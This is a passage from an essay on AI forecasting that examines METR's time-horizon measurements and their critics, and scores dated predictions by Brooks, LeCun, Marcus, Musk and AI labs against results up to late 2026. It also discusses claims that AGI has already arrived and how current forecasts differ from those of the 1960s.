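The individual figures are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show its limit. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged set was nearly exhausted.

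In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the more basic criticism that the tasks are too tidy. Every task must have an answer that a program can score. The tasks involve no other people or agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes along the way rarely have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group. That might make every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, but it would not by itself create a trend. The tidiness of the tasks matters more, because models may be improving faster on tidy tasks than on others.

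METR's newest tests suggest that this is a real problem. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its staff judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in programming and mathematics but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good.

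The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have the same limitation, but they are hard to dismiss. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and experts surveyed in 2025 disagreed widely about whether AI would solve any of them by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. The proof came about 14 years before that deadline, so the 81% forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.04 and the 30% forecast gets 0.49.

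### The case that general AI is further off

Naam makes the strongest current argument for longer timelines, because he starts from what AI does inside the companies that build it. By his calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He writes that "reality is messy" and that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

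Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the material. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33 times to about three, but it would not explain why the internal figure is growing slowly. Researchers may be giving the models vaguer and harder tasks as the models improve. If so, the length of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, which is close to Naam's argument.

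OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Success varied a lot with the type of work, and people remained central to the research. A system like this can speed up research considerably without coming close to replacing researchers. But a company doesn't need agents that succeed 80% of the time if it can easily check their work and run them again.

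Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's first study provided little information about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The first claim still seems right, but the second depended on a seven-month doubling time, which proved too long.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has the best documented record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions with dates, and he has promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

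| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, although they are a form of deep learning |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns | In the laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Close; ChatGPT came out in late 2022 |
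| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a large American city | No earlier than 2032 | Too late; Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not in his lifetime | Open |

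Brooks would add that people still remotely help Waymo cars that get stuck. In his latest scorecard, of 1 January 2026, he predicted that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

His record is good so far, partly because of how he phrased the predictions. His "no earlier than 2048" for a robot dog can be proved wrong only if someone builds one before then. Recent results best support his doubts about robots' hands and about robots working in homes, since the household robots described earlier failed most often when they had to carry out a plan. Those doubts don't apply to a forecast that AI will automate research done on computers, because that research doesn't require handling objects.

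Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues instead that models trained to predict text lack a model of the physical world, and that making them bigger won't be enough to reach human-level AI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. His broader claim may still be right, because developers no longer rely on size alone but also train models on images, and by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. If those methods are enough, LeCun could be right about bigger text models but wrong about when human-level AI will arrive.

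### Dated claims that have come due

Enough of the recent forecasts have reached their dates to allow a first comparison of the two sides.

| Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (2024): AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus (2025): no AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right by most definitions |
| Dario Amodei (March 2025): AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for software in general; Amodei says it was true of many teams at Anthropic |
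| Sam Altman (2025): systems that find new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI (2025): an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measurements; debatable |
| Amodei (2025): AI better than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| LeCun (2022): text models will not learn that an object moves with its table | Never | Wrong |
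| Bryan Caplan (2023): no AI will get As on five of six of his economics exams | January 2029 | Probably lost; GPT-4 earned an A within two months |
| Marcus (2022): AI will not convert arbitrary written proofs into checkable form | 2029 | Open, but doubtful |
| Marcus (2022): AI will not work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | 2029 | Open |

The laboratory leaders' wrong forecasts were mostly about how widely AI would match or replace people, while the sceptics' were about particular things it would not be able to do. Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than "any single human" was wrong partly because every person is still smarter than AI at something. Caplan and LeCun chose specific written problems, the area where models improved fastest. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", chose a more varied set of tasks that included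 work in a kitchen.

Whether OpenAI met its goal of building a research intern depends on the standard used. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system meets that definition even if it completes such tasks only sometimes. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of the tasks that took two to four hours. An employer who expected an intern to finish most assignments would not consider the goal met. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will need a stricter test if outsiders are to believe the result.

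Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 is still open. They made it in 2002 through Long Bets, a site for public wagers, with $20,000 at stake. Their test is much harder to pass than Turing's. Three judges each hold two-hour written conversations with the machine and with each of three people. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

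Machines have already passed Turing's own version. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which each judge chatted with both a person and a machine. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Turing had forecast 30% by about 2000, so this came about 25 years late. The bet's two hours give an expert judge far more time to find a weakness, and a judge can also spot a machine because it shows too much knowledge. Nobody has announced a test under the bet's full rules. Kurzweil has three years left and is probably now the favourite, though winning mainly requires a machine that is good at imitation, not one that can do everyone's job.

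### Claims that AGI is already here

Several people think that AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that it had arrived, because models could handle a wide range of subjects and tasks, including some their makers had not planned for. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1940s computer, which was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. Vahid Kazemi, an engineer at OpenAI, claimed in December 2024 that the company had reached AGI in the sense of "better than most humans at most tasks". In *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that we should judge machines as we judge people, by breadth and reasonable depth. They thought it unfair to expect AI to be an expert in everything, since no person is.

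If the standard is breadth, the claim was defensible in 2023 and is easy to defend now. Kazemi's version depends on how one counts tasks, since it holds for most written exam questions but not for most of a nurse's or plumber's daily work. AGI has not arrived by OpenAI's older standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, because OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. HLMI is further away, as it covers every task.

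In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that compares models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thought. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. A single threshold for AGI hides such differences between abilities. Someone who announces that AGI has arrived may agree with a sceptic about everything a particular model can do and disagree only about whether to call it AGI.

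### How today's forecasts differ from those of the 1960s

When Herbert Simon made his predictions in 1957, he had a handful of programs and no way to measure how far they were from human ability. Forecasters now have several years of measurements on a common scale. These should make short extrapolations more accurate, and so far the main error has been to expect too little progress. The measurements help less with predicting the date of general AI, because nobody knows where it falls on the scale. Lifland and colleagues concede in their August update that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

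The upper end of I. J. Good's 1962 cost estimate for a thinking machine is roughly $55 billion in today's money, while companies have spent hundreds of billions on data centres and chips, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. This difference matters for the accuracy of forecasts because a shortage of computing power was one reason the early ones failed, as chess showed. But spending can't keep multiplying for long, and a forecast that depends on continued growth also assumes that investors will keep funding it.

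Breadth is probably the most important difference between current models and the programs of the 1950s. Each of those programs did one thing, and forecasters assumed that the methods used to prove theorems would also work for understanding language. A single model now writes software, proves theorems, answers medical questions and, with a speech system attached, books a dentist's appointment. Forecasters who extrapolate from these abilities to general intelligence assume much less than Simon did, and they don't have to guess whether one method can cover many subjects.

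The incentives to exaggerate have grown. Simon stood to gain some prestige and research money, whereas Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR found that the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison gives good reason to discount what people in the industry say about their own productivity. Outside measurements deserve more trust, though METR depends on the companies for access and free computing credits.

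Today's forecasters are also about as close-knit as the early ones. The AI Futures Project's office is one floor above METR's, and Cotra, who now works at METR, is married to Christiano. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is wrong, many of the November 2026 revisions are wrong for the same reason.

Forecasters in both periods relied on problems with clear answers, and Dreyfus criticized Simon partly for this. Today's models are also strongest where a program can check the answer, and METR found them weakest at judging what is worth doing. The new forecasts can be checked sooner because they cover less time. Simon's critics had to wait ten years to score him, but a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be scored within thirteen months.
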